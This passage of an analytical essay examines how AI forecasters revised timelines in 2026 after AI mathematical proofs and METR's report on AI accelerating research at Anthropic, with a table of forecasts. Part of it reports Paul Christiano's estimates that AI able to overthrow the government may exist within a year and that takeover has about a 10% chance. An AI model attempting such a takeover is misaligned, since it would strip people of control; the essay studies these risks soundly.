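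Someone who changes a standard afterwards should accept the consequences of having been wrong. Williams reports that superforecasters (forecasters with excellent contest records) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Suppose one of them also gave a 20% chance that AI could outsmart people. That forecaster can't now say that an AI without that ability had an 80% chance of solving one. Out of 1,000 cases, AI would lack the ability in 800, and an 80% success rate in those cases alone would produce 640 solutions. The 10% forecast implies only 100 solutions in all 1,000 cases.

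The forecast doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. The forecaster might have thought a solution 10% likely whether or not the claim was true, which makes the ratio 1. Or they might have given the claim a 20% chance of being true, and thought a solution 42% likely if it was true and 2% likely if it was false. The overall forecast is still 10%, but the ratio is 21. So a sceptic who didn't expect the proof can consistently call it weak evidence. But they have been badly wrong about what AI can do, and should be less sure of their other beliefs about what it can't do.

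Litt suggests asking whether the same proof would have been exciting if a person had written it. This question helps people judge AI mathematics fairly, but it is less useful for predicting a system's other abilities. It is fairer to ask sceptics to say now what would impress them, as Litt did when he told Epoch AI that he would look for an interesting new definition, a question or conjecture that showed taste, some theory-building, or a technique with no real precursor in the literature. If AI systems do these things but still fail at practical tasks such as planning a wedding, those who treat mathematical success as evidence of broader ability will need to explain why.

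### What changed forecasters' minds in 2026

Several well-known forecasters published short timelines in November 2026. Their forecasts cover different milestones and mostly concern future systems, so the numbers in the table are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 | Main evidence or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Mathematics, and signs that AI is speeding up AI research |
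| The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | METR's study of Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | A 1 in 3 chance, on the current path, of AI able to overthrow the government within a year | Signs that AI research is close to automating itself |
| Ege Erdil | A 10–20% chance within three years that AI sets off a huge burst of progress by improving its own software | Doubts that this feedback would continue for long |

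Patel gives the most weight to mathematics, calling its progress "a really important update", but begins with evidence from inside AI companies, including OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. At the beginning of the summer, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most were each using about $1,000 worth a day. By the end of August, the figure was more than $7,000.

The AI Futures Project is the best case for separating the two kinds of evidence, because it regularly publishes updates with reasons. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward the date when they expected AI to replace human programmers in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons they listed were about programming, such as the length of coding tasks new models could complete. On August 16, after the unit-distance result and two weeks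 after OpenAI's ten theorems, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Their new methods used AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

The large change came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's report as the biggest source of evidence for it. They calculate from the report that AI progress at Anthropic has been about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that AI could replace the best human researchers before 2029, and now all the authors think this will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually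 all tasks before 2028.

In the meantime, OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results. These may have had some influence, since the authors say many factors did. But several of the simple methods in the November update extrapolate from trends in AI research, such as how much of Anthropic's work AI does, and none of them counts famous problems.

Mowshowitz describes Christiano's forecasts as another reaction to METR's report. The 1 in 3 figure is about whether a system powerful enough to take over will exist. Christiano puts the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The gap makes sense because a system that could seize power might not try. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of eventual disaster if companies press ahead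 as fast as they can.

Erdil spoke a week after the Riemann proof, so he had seen all the famous results and still gave only 10–20%. He told Patel that he differed from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over the software feedback loop, that is, whether AI systems with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data could keep finding large improvements, so that perhaps ten years of progress would take six months. He thinks the evidence so far is too weak for high confidence that they could. More theorems would do little to settle the disagreement, because it is about how far improvements in AI research would go.

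These forecasts also depend on each other, much as the mathematical results do. The AI Futures Project and Christiano were both reacting to METR's report, and Patel cites it too. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström had already begun shortening his timelines when he heard Christiano talk to Patel, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview added "further fuel" to the process. Treating these four worried experts as separate pieces of evidence would therefore count much of METR's report four times.

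METR's report from inside Anthropic should not have been a complete surprise. Mowshowitz thinks many people who revised their opinions in November should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how much AI was speeding up their work. His criticism is slightly unfair, because a company's statements about itself are weaker evidence than an outside investigation. But anyone who already believed the companies should not have changed their opinion much when METR largely agreed with them.
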